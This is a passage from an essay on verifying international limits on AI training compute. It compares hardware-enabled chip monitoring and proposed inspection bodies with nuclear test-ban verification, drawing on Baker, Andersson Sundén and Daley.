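Patterns of chip use reveal a little about what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that the number of chips, their steady heavy use and the way they exchange data could distinguish the largest training runs from other work. Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processors to issue receipts that would reveal more, by recording which data went into a job and how the chips processed them. They admit that an operator might bring in the results of other computing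 by labelling them as training data.

The limit will also become outdated as training methods improve. If a developer can train the same model with a quarter of the computing, a run at a quarter of the limit will produce what the limit was meant to prevent, even though every signature will be valid. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. A ban on nuclear explosions doesn't have this problem, because the significance of a one-kiloton explosion has not changed between 1996 and 2026.

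### How others judge the comparison

Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verifying AI agreements, makes the most thorough optimistic case. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system of each type, including the test-ban network. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, every foreseeable difficulty in monitoring AI chips would be one that states have already managed in the nuclear case. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases, which are surely more sensitive than the locations of data centres.

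Baker's conclusion depends on a lot of preparation, including secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete monitoring system that states can later strengthen. Baker also matches each difficulty with a nuclear agreement that overcame it, but an AI agreement would have to overcome them all at once.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues borrow most directly from the test ban. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, they found that treaties with many members use inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as treaties between two states, and that such bodies rely far more on remote monitoring. They propose a new AI organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, partly modelled on the CTBTO, with inspections as a back-up.

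The monitoring network proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and voluntary company reports. Most of this would come from the states and companies under suspicion, so the network would lack the independence that makes the test-ban stations valuable. Their proposal for starting inspections is stronger. An unexplained anomaly in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, without the vote that the test-ban treaty requires, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The threshold would need careful testing, or ordinary hardware failures would trigger constant inspections.

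Sceptics criticise the IAEA as a model for AI more often than they criticise the CTBTO. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, also urges governments to consider the model's limitations. Krawec responds by judging the tools one at a time, and several of them need no new agency.

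Daley's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every device worked. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year for a complete test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

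Daley nevertheless takes encouragement from the test ban, which shows that rivals can develop and test monitoring methods before they agree on any limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this, and its methods later went into the treaty. Daley proposes that AI companies, chip makers and government agencies begin similar trials now, in much shorter cycles, and measure both what each system detects and what confidential information it exposes.
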